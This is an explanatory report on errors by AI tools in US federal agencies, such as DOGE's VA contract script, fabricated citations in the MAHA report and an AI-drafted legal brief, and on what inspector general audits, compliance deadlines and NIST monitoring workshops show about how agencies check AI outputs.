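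The tool classed most new applicants as experienced, although many had never worked for any police force. ICE discovered this itself, then began reviewing new hires' résumés by hand and recalling recruits to the academy. The two officials, whom NBC did not name, weren't sure how many recruits had received the wrong training, and it was unclear how many of those had started making arrests. The officials said that field offices give new officers more training before sending them out, and that the affected recruits had probably received it. Nothing they said establishes that anyone was hurt as a result.

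The wrong label may also have affected background checks. Recruits with police experience faced less scrutiny in theirs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE skipped basic checks in rush for recruits, whistleblower says* (2026). If ICE relied on the tool's labels there too, some recruits with no police experience may have had lighter checks than they should have. However, the article doesn't mention the tool, and ICE says it vets every applicant properly. ICE also lengthened its academy course in July 2026 and told past graduates to attend more training, but this may have been unrelated to the sorting error.

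Neither account of the tool says whether anyone was supposed to check its labels. Checking them would have been easy. Even if only a fifth of the people in the online group had no police experience, someone reading 20 of the group's résumés at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one such person. Under White House rules, hiring tools like this one are presumed to be high-impact AI, but agencies still had about six months to document their compliance.

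The tool may not have been very sophisticated. It looked for one word, as a keyword filter does, and a language model asked whether someone had been a police officer would probably not mistake a compliance officer for one.

### Contracts and grants marked for cancellation

In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia did much of the sorting at VA. He was a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Lavingia had no experience in government or health care and finished the first version of his script on his second day. The script used an OpenAI model to assess from each contract's text whether VA could do without it. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable," Lavingia's word for ones to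 cancel.

ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, so this case is unusually well documented. In a companion article, ProPublica described several flaws in the instructions Lavingia gave the model. The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, which often contain little about the work. The instructions exempted "direct patient care" but included little about how VA works or what supports that care. The model therefore flagged internet service for VA offices. It also recommended canceling a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, even though it had filled in every field for that contract as "not found".

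The model also misread contract values. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same figure repeated, and the correct amounts were in a public database.

Lavingia and VA both said that people reviewed the list. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values, that no contract ended without human review, and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. VA said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In an earlier round of cuts, before Lavingia arrived, managers had sometimes given staff only a few hours and 255 characters to defend a contract. ProPublica did not establish that the same limits applied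 to the AI's list, but if they did, reviewers could hardly have made up for what the model hadn't read.

The way DOGE revised the script made wrong flags more likely. Every correction it made to the instructions in response to past mistakes addressed contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one of these corrections probably followed a colleague's complaint that the script was not aggressive enough. Nobody seems to have corrected the instructions after the model flagged something VA needed.

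ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. VA officials may have read the full contracts and canceled them for their own reasons, or they may have trusted the AI's flags. VA's records don't establish how many of the cancellations the AI caused. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King complained that the list of cancellations VA gave them in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies," according to a later ProPublica report. Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee eventually counted 655 canceled contracts, dozens more than VA had disclosed, ProPublica reported.

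DOGE staff also used ChatGPT to look for grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and writers. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding DEI. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, according to federal judge McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. ChatGPT had flagged one of them, a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's heating and cooling system, as DEI. This emerged from court documents almost a year later, according to *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026). Officials using ChatGPT had also labeled an anthology of short stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI.

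The government argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT, not the government. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument," PBS reported, and in May 2026 she ruled for the grantees. By her reasoning, more accurate labels would not have made the cancellations lawful, because the Constitution limits the government's power to penalize viewpoints. Checking AI outputs for errors therefore can't fix cases like this one, in which the agency shouldn't have set the task.

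### Invented studies, quotations and towns

In the other three cases, agencies published or filed something that an AI had partly made up.

On May 22, 2025, a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* showed that seven of the report's sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a paper on teenagers' anxiety, told reporters that she hadn't written it. Some of the real papers did not support the claims the report cited them for. The report used a study of college students as evidence about children's sleep. It also cited a review as showing that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review had not looked at therapy.

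Officials did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and referred the question to Kennedy's department. But some of the web addresses in the references contained "oaicite," text that ChatGPT can leave in its answers. A Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald called this a definitive sign of AI. The text is good evidence that ChatGPT supplied some of the references. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the missing papers, though that is the most likely explanation, since language models often make up references that look right. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni called the fake papers a hallmark of AI in an interview with Tuquero (2025). Tuquero's article, *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, counts four invented papers rather than seven.

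The White House removed several of the markers the day the story came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts scrutinize 'MAHA' report's AI use*, and officials replaced the missing sources. The department said the substance of the report had not changed. That was roughly true of the figures on teenagers' anxiety, for which officials found a real survey with similar numbers, but not of the asthma claim. The original said that doctors overprescribed drugs in an estimated 25–40% of mild cases, a figure whose only visible support was the fake citation. The new version says only that there is evidence of overprescription.

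Checking the citations would not have taken long. NOTUS's reporters went through all 522 in five days, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. Even a random sample of 50 would very likely have turned up one of the dozens of broken links and wrong details, which would have been a reason to check the rest. The sample would have had only about a 51% chance of including at least one of the seven invented papers.

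Invented quotations in a legal brief can be just as easy to check, and lawyers have a professional duty to check them. In December 2025 Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney in North Carolina, was defending the Pentagon against a lawsuit challenging limits on coverage of weight-loss drugs. He filed a brief that misdescribed three appeals court decisions and attributed several made-up quotations to them. He also cited page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295. The plaintiff, Derence Fivehouse, a retired Air Force colonel and lawyer who was representing himself, pointed out the errors in his reply, according to *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina.

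Renfer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and he didn't mention AI. At a hearing on March 10, 2026, Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers questioned him about each error. Renfer then admitted that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The judge did not believe all of this, because the brief wasn't due for another week.

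The US attorney who ran the office said he had suspected AI but this was the first time he'd heard it confirmed, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Lawyer Quits Before Judicial Scolding for AI Brief Error* (2026). Eleven weeks had passed since the filing. Lawyers and a judge had known for much of that time which quotations were false, but the only person who knew where they came from had not said. An office that doesn't record when its staff use AI may count an error like this as ordinary carelessness.

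ABA Journal's *Federal judge limits sanction for DOJ attorney fired over AI errors* reports that Renfer planned to resign, but the Justice Department fired him first. Judge Numbers publicly reprimanded him in an order that Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors* (2026) reported in late April. The US attorney had already told his staff to check every quotation against the original by eye, and required every lawyer in the office to take two courses on professional conduct. Both measures depend on the lawyer who drafts the brief. The errors wasted the court's and Fivehouse's time but don't seem to have changed the case, since Numbers found the legal arguments themselves were valid.

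In the least harmful case, the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for part of Idaho in early 2026 that showed two nonexistent towns, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod." The service told Mellen (*‘Whata Bod’*) that the office had used AI to draw the base map and had quickly corrected it. The office posted the map on a Saturday and deleted it on Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* reports that the replacement also looked AI-generated but had fewer mistakes.

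The Weather Service rigorously tests new forecast products and has a policy of labeling experimental ones, a retired employee told Mellen. Apparently it did not think of social media images as products. The service does not forbid AI in public posts, though it said such use was uncommon. In November, another office, in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a map with misspelled place names and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model. The service did not confirm that AI had made that map. If AI did make it, a warning to other offices might have prevented the Missoula map.

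### Who found the errors

| Case | How someone could have seen the error | Who could have checked | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE recruits | Read the résumé | Not known | ICE | Not known, perhaps weeks |
| VA contracts | Read the whole contract, or sort the list by value | VA contracting and senior staff | VA staff found the wrong values, according to Lavingia; reporters found other errors | Under three months until publication |
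| Humanities grants | Read the grant description | The officials who ended the grants | The lawsuit made the errors public | Almost a year until press reports |
| MAHA report | Search for the paper's title | The officials who published it | Reporters | One week |
| Court brief | Look up the cited opinion | The lawyer who filed it | The opposing party | By his next filing |
| Weather map | Know the area, or look at another map | The local office | Not known; the office acted when a reporter asked | Two days |

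Someone with the résumé, the full contract or the cited opinion could have found most of these errors without knowing anything about AI. Similarly, the most common failure in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues was that participants never ran a test that could have exposed the defect. Renfer had 30 years of legal experience and knew how to look up a case, but didn't. Requiring people to open the source would probably have helped more in these cases than training them to recognize the typical mistakes of language models.

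Formally assigning a reviewer also made little difference. Renfer was responsible for checking his own brief, and VA says that several people reviewed its contract decisions. These cases seldom show what information the reviewers had, how long they spent or what they rejected. For VA, those details would show whether the staff stopped hundreds of bad cancellations or approved most of what the script flagged.

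Outsiders found errors quickly when they could see both the output and the material needed to check it. Anyone could look up the MAHA report's citations or the towns on the map. The VA errors became widely known only after someone gave ProPublica the list, even though Lavingia had put a version of his code online in late March. The grantees needed a lawsuit to get the information. A job applicant whom an AI tool wrongly ranks last usually sees neither the ranking nor the other applicants' résumés, so he is very unlikely to discover the mistake.

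Fivehouse was also an unusual opponent because he was a lawyer with a personal reason to read the brief closely. Many people who represent themselves would not have known that a quotation was false. Numbers wrote that such errors could go unnoticed because some judges lack the time to check every citation and some clients can't afford to have their lawyers do it. A court might then decide a case based on law that doesn't exist.

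### Errors that never make the news

These cases can't show how often agency staff catch AI errors, because they include only errors that got past staff. Suppose staff catch 950 of every 1,000 wrong outputs before they leave the agency. Only the other 50 can become incidents of this kind, and outsiders might find every one that comes to light. A list of those incidents could make the staff's check look useless even though it catches 95% of errors. If a forecaster in another office had noticed a fake town and deleted it before posting, newspapers would have had no reason to report it.

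Errors that people report themselves tend to get less attention. Numbers's order mentions an assistant federal public defender in the same district who voluntarily told the court that a sentencing memorandum contained cases an AI had invented. The judge let her file a corrected version. Nobody knows how many other lawyers found invented cases and removed them before filing.

Reporters also choose what to investigate, and DOGE, Kennedy and ICE were already controversial, while "Whata Bod" is funny. An AI-drafted letter that gives one veteran the wrong appeal deadline could do more harm than the "Whata Bod" map but would make a weaker story. Errors in internal records are hard for outsiders to see. Gizmodo's article on the ICE tool mentions an agent who gave ChatGPT limited information about a use of force and had it make up the rest of his report. That case became public in November 2025,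 but most such reports stay in an agency's files.

The evidence for the six cases is uneven. Renfer admitted under oath that he used AI, and anyone can compare his brief with the opinions it cites. ProPublica had the VA script and showed it to half a dozen experts, all of whom found it flawed. The Weather Service confirmed its mistake. The ICE story rests on two anonymous officials, and the later articles in The Independent and Gizmodo repeat NBC's reporting without confirming it. The officials' account is specific and plausible, but a record of who received which training would be much better evidence, especially of how many people the error affected.

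Incident reports also can't show whether errors are becoming more common. Agencies disclose far more uses of AI each year, so incidents could have multiplied even if each tool became more accurate. Reporters have also learned how to find errors, for instance by searching references for "oaicite." That search stops working once someone deletes the marker, as the White House did within a week of publishing the MAHA report.

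## What government auditors and public inventories found

Federal law gives inspectors general and GAO access to an agency's records and staff, so they can examine more than the AI outputs that outsiders get to see. In 2026 inspectors general reported on AI at VA, the IRS and the Department of Agriculture, and all three found checks that the agency had skipped or had no record of. Their findings are mostly about records and procedures, so they are little help in estimating how often the AI was wrong.

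### No mention of AI in VA's error reports

VA OIG began its review of chat tools on October 14, 2025, lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown, and finished analyzing its evidence on February 5, 2026. The inspectors interviewed leaders of VA's health and technology offices and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They did not compare AI-drafted notes with what happened during patients' visits.

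VA lets its staff enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, Microsoft's Copilot Chat and the department's own VA GPT. A doctor might paste in a patient's history, ask for a note and copy the answer into the medical record. VA had no way to measure how many clinicians did this. Its two online forums about AI had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. That suggests wide interest, but people can join a forum without using the tools on patients' records.

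Two employees had built an app for sharing prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care and six for other clinical purposes. People who share prompts are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, so these proportions may not match what most clinicians do. But the prompts do show that staff were using the tools for clinical work, even though one of VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions."

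VA required safeguards for Ambient AI Scribe but not for the chat tools, which do much the same job. Leaders who compared the chat tools to search engines left it to each user to check the output. One of them said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level," which in practice meant the doctor reading the draft. The comparison to search engines fails partly because a doctor can judge who wrote a web page, while a drafted note may contain an invented symptom next to a real one with nothing to tell them apart.

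VA's AI leaders introduced the chat tools without working with its National Center for Patient Safety. The center's AI lead recalled one meeting about AI with the digital health office and several unsuccessful attempts to make contact. In 2025 the center asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the incident reporting system with VA, to add AI to the menu of causes, but got no formal decision.

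VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that VA's health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspectors considered the problem urgent enough to publish a warning in January, five months before the full review.

The inspectors also searched the reporting system for any mention of AI and found none, although staff submit about 180,000 reports a year. Staff may still have reported AI errors, because the form has no AI category and someone reporting such an error might not mention AI. "We don't have the best answer yet," the center's AI lead told the inspectors.

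Suppose clinicians sign 100,000 AI-drafted notes in a year, and 1,000 of them contain a serious error that the clinician missed. Someone later notices 5% of those errors, or 50, and reports ten. If each report has a one in 20 chance of mentioning AI, a search for AI will find nothing about 60% of the time. With only 100 serious errors, the same rates would produce one report, and the search would find nothing 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that a search could easily find nothing whether the tools had caused 100 serious errors or 1,000, so finding no reports is weak evidence that errors are rare.

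Investigators also couldn't check a sample of AI-written notes, because VA couldn't tell which notes AI had written. The empty search isn't evidence of harm either, and the inspectors did not identify any patient injured because of an AI-written note.

VA's under secretary for health, John Bartrum, agreed with two of the three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. His staff plan to define which clinical uses of chat tools are acceptable, test the tools before deployment, monitor them afterward and set penalties for misuse. The patient safety center will teach staff to recognize and report errors that involve AI, and it wants investigators to consider AI when they look for the root cause of an incident. VA aims to carry out all three recommendations by April 2027, about 18 months after the inspectors began asking questions. It has already put a patient safety representative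 on its AI assessment subcommittee.

### Missing records at the IRS

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, issued *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices* on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The auditors examined five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS decide which cases to work on. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than the current White House memo.

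Four of the five also had no records of tests on their data. Program managers and data scientists told the auditors they had checked the data and found it fit for use. Management agreed better documentation would help but had not made it a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

The staff may well have done the checks, and one of the five uses had detailed records of its testing, so at least one team worked carefully. But a written record would let others see which fields they checked, for which tax year, and how many values were missing or implausible. A new analyst who finds that 4% of returns lack an income field this year needs last year's figure to know whether something has broken. The models also drew on a data warehouse. According to its web page, users should not rely on it in place of the original systems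 for operational decisions. That warning may not matter if an examiner later opens the actual return, but it is a good reason to record how staff decided the data were fit to use.

Staff cuts make undocumented checks riskier, because the person who did a check may be the only one who knows about it. The IRS research division, which manages the data warehouse and the AI inventory, lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026). It rehired some, but reassigned many of its remaining AI staff to other work. The chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff by May 2025 and suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI uses. GAO warned that the IRS could deploy AI without the resources to ensure that people use it responsibly.

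The cuts may also reduce the ground truth available to the IRS. One official told GAO that the agency might shelve a model that flags returns for audit because it might not have enough staff to do the audits. Others said that fewer audits would mean less data for training models. The agency would also have fewer audit results for checking the models it keeps.

The IRS agreed with both of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had introduced standard data quality evaluations on July 13, 2026, and would complete the impact assessments by November, seven months after the White House deadline. Its research managers said that, as of July, the Treasury Department had not given them guidance on how to carry out the White House memo. Agencies were supposed to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply by April, unless they had a waiver, but in September the IRS still described these uses as "currently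 deployed."

### Unauthorized systems at the Department of Agriculture

Between July 2025 and March 2026, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general inspected all 82 AI uses that the department had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of them had gone into operation without an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to let a computer system run and to accept its risks. The department's security tracking system had no entry for those 73. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in that system, leaving seven of the 82 with their paperwork in order.

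An authorization to operate mainly concerns security, such as whether an intruder could get at the data, so whether a tool is authorized doesn't establish whether its outputs are accurate. But the department must keep monitoring systems after it authorizes them, and its security staff can't monitor a system they don't know exists.

The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they were high-impact, and asked for the department's analysis of whether they were. The department's technology office had not performed or documented those reviews. Until the department decides whether a tool is high-impact, it cannot tell whether the rules require testing it. The inspectors chose the eight uses deliberately, so this sample cannot be used to estimate how many of the 82 are high-impact.

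The department had met several of the White House's other requirements by appointing a Chief AI Officer and publishing an AI strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory. But it lacked most of the rules and checks that would affect how employees use a tool. It had not updated its policies to cover AI, written a policy on generative AI or put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place. USDA OIG attributed the gaps to a decision to put AI adoption ahead of cybersecurity and governance.

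The department agreed with all four recommendations and gave target dates between June and December 2026. It plans to require a standard impact assessment for every AI use and to add an AI checklist to technology purchases. It was also considering paying an outside company to test and validate AI products. That testing would come closest to measuring wrong outputs, but the department had no date for it as of March.

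### What the inventories leave out

Auditors usually start from an agency's list of AI systems, and those lists are often incomplete. The Department of Agriculture compiles its list by asking the owners of AI systems once a year to describe them. Its inspectors could not verify that the list was complete or accurate. Employees who use chatbots without permission, a practice security staff call shadow AI, are unlikely to report them.

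The public sees even less. The Treasury Department's January 2026 inventory listed 61 AI uses at the IRS, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. A month earlier, the IRS's internal inventory had 225. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains part of the gap. It counted 126 active uses in June 2025 and found that 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research that agencies don't have to report, which left 61 for the public list. The rise from 126 to 225 could be rapid growth, or the two counts may have included different things.

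*GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that even the internal list omitted AI tools used in criminal investigations, and that more than a quarter of its entries did not state the expected benefits. An auditor has trouble judging whether a tool is working without a record of what it was supposed to achieve.

These problems predate the current rules. In an earlier government-wide review, GAO found that agencies had not met all the federal requirements and made 35 recommendations. At the time, 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI.

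An inventory can also list a tool without showing what people use it for. VA's inspectors learned from the prompt-sharing app that doctors use a general-purpose chat tool to write medical notes, which an inventory entry for the tool would not show.

### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3 deadline and compared some of their answers with their updated inventories. The table shows the agencies' status in April, and some may have finished since.

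| Agency | What it did by April 2026 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Applied all the practices to its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information; paused or ended any use that fell short | Nothing, according to the department |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on compliance for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development | Nothing, according to the department |
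| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Monitoring procedures and an independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; applied some of the practices to two other uses | Neither of those listed an appeal process |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact | Some practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses | Nothing, because the requirements no longer applied |

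The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services did not answer FedScoop or post updated inventories. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identities against a database. A wrong match could lead officers to detain the wrong person, so the public has good reason to want evidence that the app was tested. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

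An agency can comply by carrying out the practices, withdrawing the tool, reclassifying it or getting a waiver. Only carrying out the practices requires anyone to test the tool. Withdrawing a tool does end the risk, and VA may have been unable to show that the four uses it retired or returned to development were safe, in which case the deadline worked as intended.

Reclassifying a tool can also be correct. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and helping scientists write emails probably doesn't affect anyone's rights or safety. But VA doctors were drafting medical notes with a related Microsoft product. The risk depends on the task, so an agency that classifies a general-purpose tool once, by name, may misclassify some of its uses.

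Waivers were rare. The Energy Department reported one for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department's Chief AI Officer waived the independent review, although the tool did not need one because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

The inventories record what agencies report about themselves. NASA's spokesperson said the safeguards were in place, but the agency's own inventory listed two of them as unfinished. VA reported on every high-impact use it had deployed, but this left out the chat tools because VA had not classed them as high-impact.

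### How classification decides which tools get checked

An agency that wrongly leaves a tool off its list of high-impact uses can skip the testing and monitoring without breaking a rule. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, but FedScoop reported in September 2026 that the agency's inspector general later found it had no process for identifying them. The agency had also not convened its AI governance board and had posted its first inventory two months late. Its count of zero is therefore weak evidence that it had no high-impact uses, much as VA's empty search for AI errors is weak evidence that there were none.

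The most detailed official guidance on the high-impact label is the August 2026 hiring memo by Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). He lists four kinds of use that OPM generally considers not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related materials, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking files before a final job offer, and analyzing completed hiring. Mistakes in helping evaluate applicants could do them the most harm. This use includes screening résumés, and an appendix applies similar reasoning to tools that recommend rejecting applicants or rank them by score.

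Kupor exempts these uses only if an official independently reviews the application, and the appendix lists the requirements for that review. The official must be able to reach the same result from the original documents. If the AI scores candidates, someone must be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. If the official's written reason merely restates the AI's, Kupor would treat the use as high-impact.

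Suppose two agencies use the same tool on 1,000 applications, and it recommends rejecting 600. Officials at the first agency read all 600 and write their own reasons, while officials at the second approve the list. Under Kupor's test, only the second agency has to follow the minimum practices. This makes sense if the first agency's officials catch the tool's mistakes. But at five minutes each, reading the 600 applications takes 50 hours, and the tool saves more time the less carefully officials read. During a busy month, officials at the first agency could start approving the list too, without anyone changing the paperwork.

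Kupor partly guards against this by asking agencies to revisit the classification if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as documented. Whatever the classification, agencies must verify that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly, that applicants with disabilities can get accommodations, that each hiring action is auditable, and that people found ineligible can seek reconsideration. But the memo states that it adds no requirements stricter than the White House's. An agency could therefore document a careful review procedure, decide for itself that the tool isn't high-impact, and never measure whether officials catch the tool's errors.

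Written reasons are also weak evidence of independent judgment. An official who reads the AI's summary first may write a sincere and detailed explanation that follows it closely. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, nearly everyone did some extra checking, but most still missed the hidden defect. An auditor reading only the files would have trouble telling a careful official from one who looked for evidence to support the AI's answer. A better test would be to have another official decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's summary.

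In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected to its treatment of tools that evaluate applicants. He argued that a tool's summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job even if an official makes the final decision.

### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules argue that excessive caution also does harm. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, explains that OPM issued the guidance because agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. An employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing it, while others in the agency get the benefits of faster hiring. As a result, many employees do nothing. Federal hiring takes an average of 87 days, during which applicants take other jobs and offices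 go without the staff they need.

This is a reasonable concern. An AI that drafts a job announcement for an expert to rewrite probably doesn't need an impact assessment and an independent reviewer. Reviewers' time is also limited. VA's National AI Institute, which helps oversee AI in the department's hospitals, had three employees. If they had to assess every prompt clinicians use to reword emails, they would have less time to assess the scribe. Labeling too many tools as high-impact could also teach staff to treat the assessments as a formality.

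Starr doesn't estimate how many of the 87 days AI would save, though, or how many the safeguards would add. OPM's target is 80 days, only a week less than the current average. Kupor himself reminds agencies that the label doesn't ban a tool, and VA piloted its scribe under the stricter rules. So agencies could probably apply the practices to tools that screen people out of jobs and still keep most of the benefits.

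Part of the problem is that the high-impact label brings all seven practices or none. An agency that considers the full set too burdensome has a reason to argue that its tool isn't high-impact, even if one or two of the practices would be easy and useful. An agency could, for example, check a monthly sample of rejected applicants without adopting all seven. VA could end up with something in between if it adapts only some of the scribe's safeguards for its chat tools.

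### Audits that looked at outputs

Auditors usually compare an agency's records with what the rules require. This is practical because an inspector can establish in a day that an impact assessment is missing, and the agency will seldom dispute it. Deciding whether 500 medical notes are accurate takes doctors, recordings of the visits and an agreed definition of an error. Auditors can therefore tell Congress whether an agency has a monitoring procedure, but rarely what share of its AI outputs are wrong, because they can't infer a tool's accuracy from whether its paperwork is complete.

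TIGTA has sometimes gone further. In an audit of chat services for people who owe taxes, it identified 29 responses and 44 keywords or questions for which a chatbot either gave too little information or did not recognize what the user had typed, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*. The IRS began correcting these problems after the auditors pointed them out. The counts don't show how often taxpayers ran into the problems, so they aren't an error rate, but the audit gave the IRS specific faults to fix that a review of paperwork alone would not have found.

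The auditors also tried to find out how often the live chats helped people. The IRS recorded 635,684 live chats in 2023 and 2024 and classed 290,181 of them, or 46%, as resolved. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the data were too unreliable for the auditors to calculate a precise rate. The IRS also couldn't fully explain why many chats had ended early, and it had not offered taxpayers a survey after a live chat since September 2022.

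Tax examinations give auditors better evidence. An earlier TIGTA audit found that the IRS's methods of selecting returns had led to a high percentage of examinations that ended with no change to the tax owed, according to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes. Such a result usually means the return wasn't worth examining, though the examiner may have missed something. Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs* reports that the IRS had trained its newer AI models on current tax returns instead of past audit results. TIGTA recommended using examination results, where available, to monitor and improve those models. The IRS already records these results whenever an examiner closes a case.

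## What practitioners say prevents monitoring

Auditors can establish that an agency skipped a check, but the people responsible for running it often know more about what prevented it. In April and May 2025, Rao and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three online workshops on monitoring AI after deployment. One was for 33 federal employees, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people from NIST's AI consortium, more than half of whom described themselves as academic researchers. The team also reviewed 87 papers and published its findings in March 2026.

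Fewer than one in six attendees worked for the federal government. Rao and colleagues worked from notes instead of recordings and quote participants anonymously, so readers can't tell whether a complaint came from an agency or a software company. The federal bodies they name include the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, but not VA, Treasury or Agriculture, where inspectors general found in 2026 that checks were missing.

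Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The examples for an AI scribe are illustrative.

| Category | What it measures | Example for an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of drafts that list a stopped medicine as current |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | How often the scribe fails to return a draft |
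| Human factors | How people and the system work together | How much doctors change before they sign |
| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | Whether an outsider could get at the recordings |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether the vendor deletes recordings on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether patients tell their doctors less |

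Missed errors mostly fall under functionality and human factors, so an agency could do well in the other four categories and still send out wrong letters every day.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The comparison is rough because they counted comments from the workshops but papers from the literature. Still, participants asked questions that the experiments on reviewers don't answer, such as how people's behavior changes as they get used to a system. They also doubted that pop-up surveys would help, because most users ignore them and the unhappy ones answer.

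### What to measure, and who acts on it

Participants said it is often unclear what to monitor and how. They asked whether anyone had set a performance baseline, and wanted thresholds at which a change would trigger a review. The White House memo doesn't provide these thresholds, but agencies can set their own. A benefits office could decide to investigate if more than 3% of its letters are wrong, as long as a manager is willing to choose that number and defend it later.

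Missing ground truth is a harder problem. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who write that correct answers after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable." Participants worried that organizations would then measure whatever is easy to measure, which they called the streetlight effect. For instance, an office might count how often users click a thumbs-down button, but users can't flag errors they don't notice. Participants also brought up Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. If managers reward a low correction rate, reviewers can achieve it by leaving errors uncorrected.

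Scattered logs can keep an office from working out what went wrong. For a single letter, the vendor may hold the prompt, one agency system the draft, and another the version that went out. Someone investigating a wrong appeal deadline would need all three to learn whether the AI or an employee introduced the error. If the employee used a chatbot through a personal account, the agency has no log. Reading logs also raises privacy problems because they may contain medical or tax records.

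Participants said that even when monitoring finds a problem, it may be unclear what the plan is or who can act. An analyst might notice that errors have doubled, but only the vendor can change the model and only the program's manager can suspend it. If neither has agreed in advance to act, the analyst's finding has little effect.

Participants repeatedly said that monitoring was expensive, especially for agents that work through long tasks, and that qualified people were hard to hire. One warned that an organization without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence." Another complained that an organization could take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the rules on human subjects.

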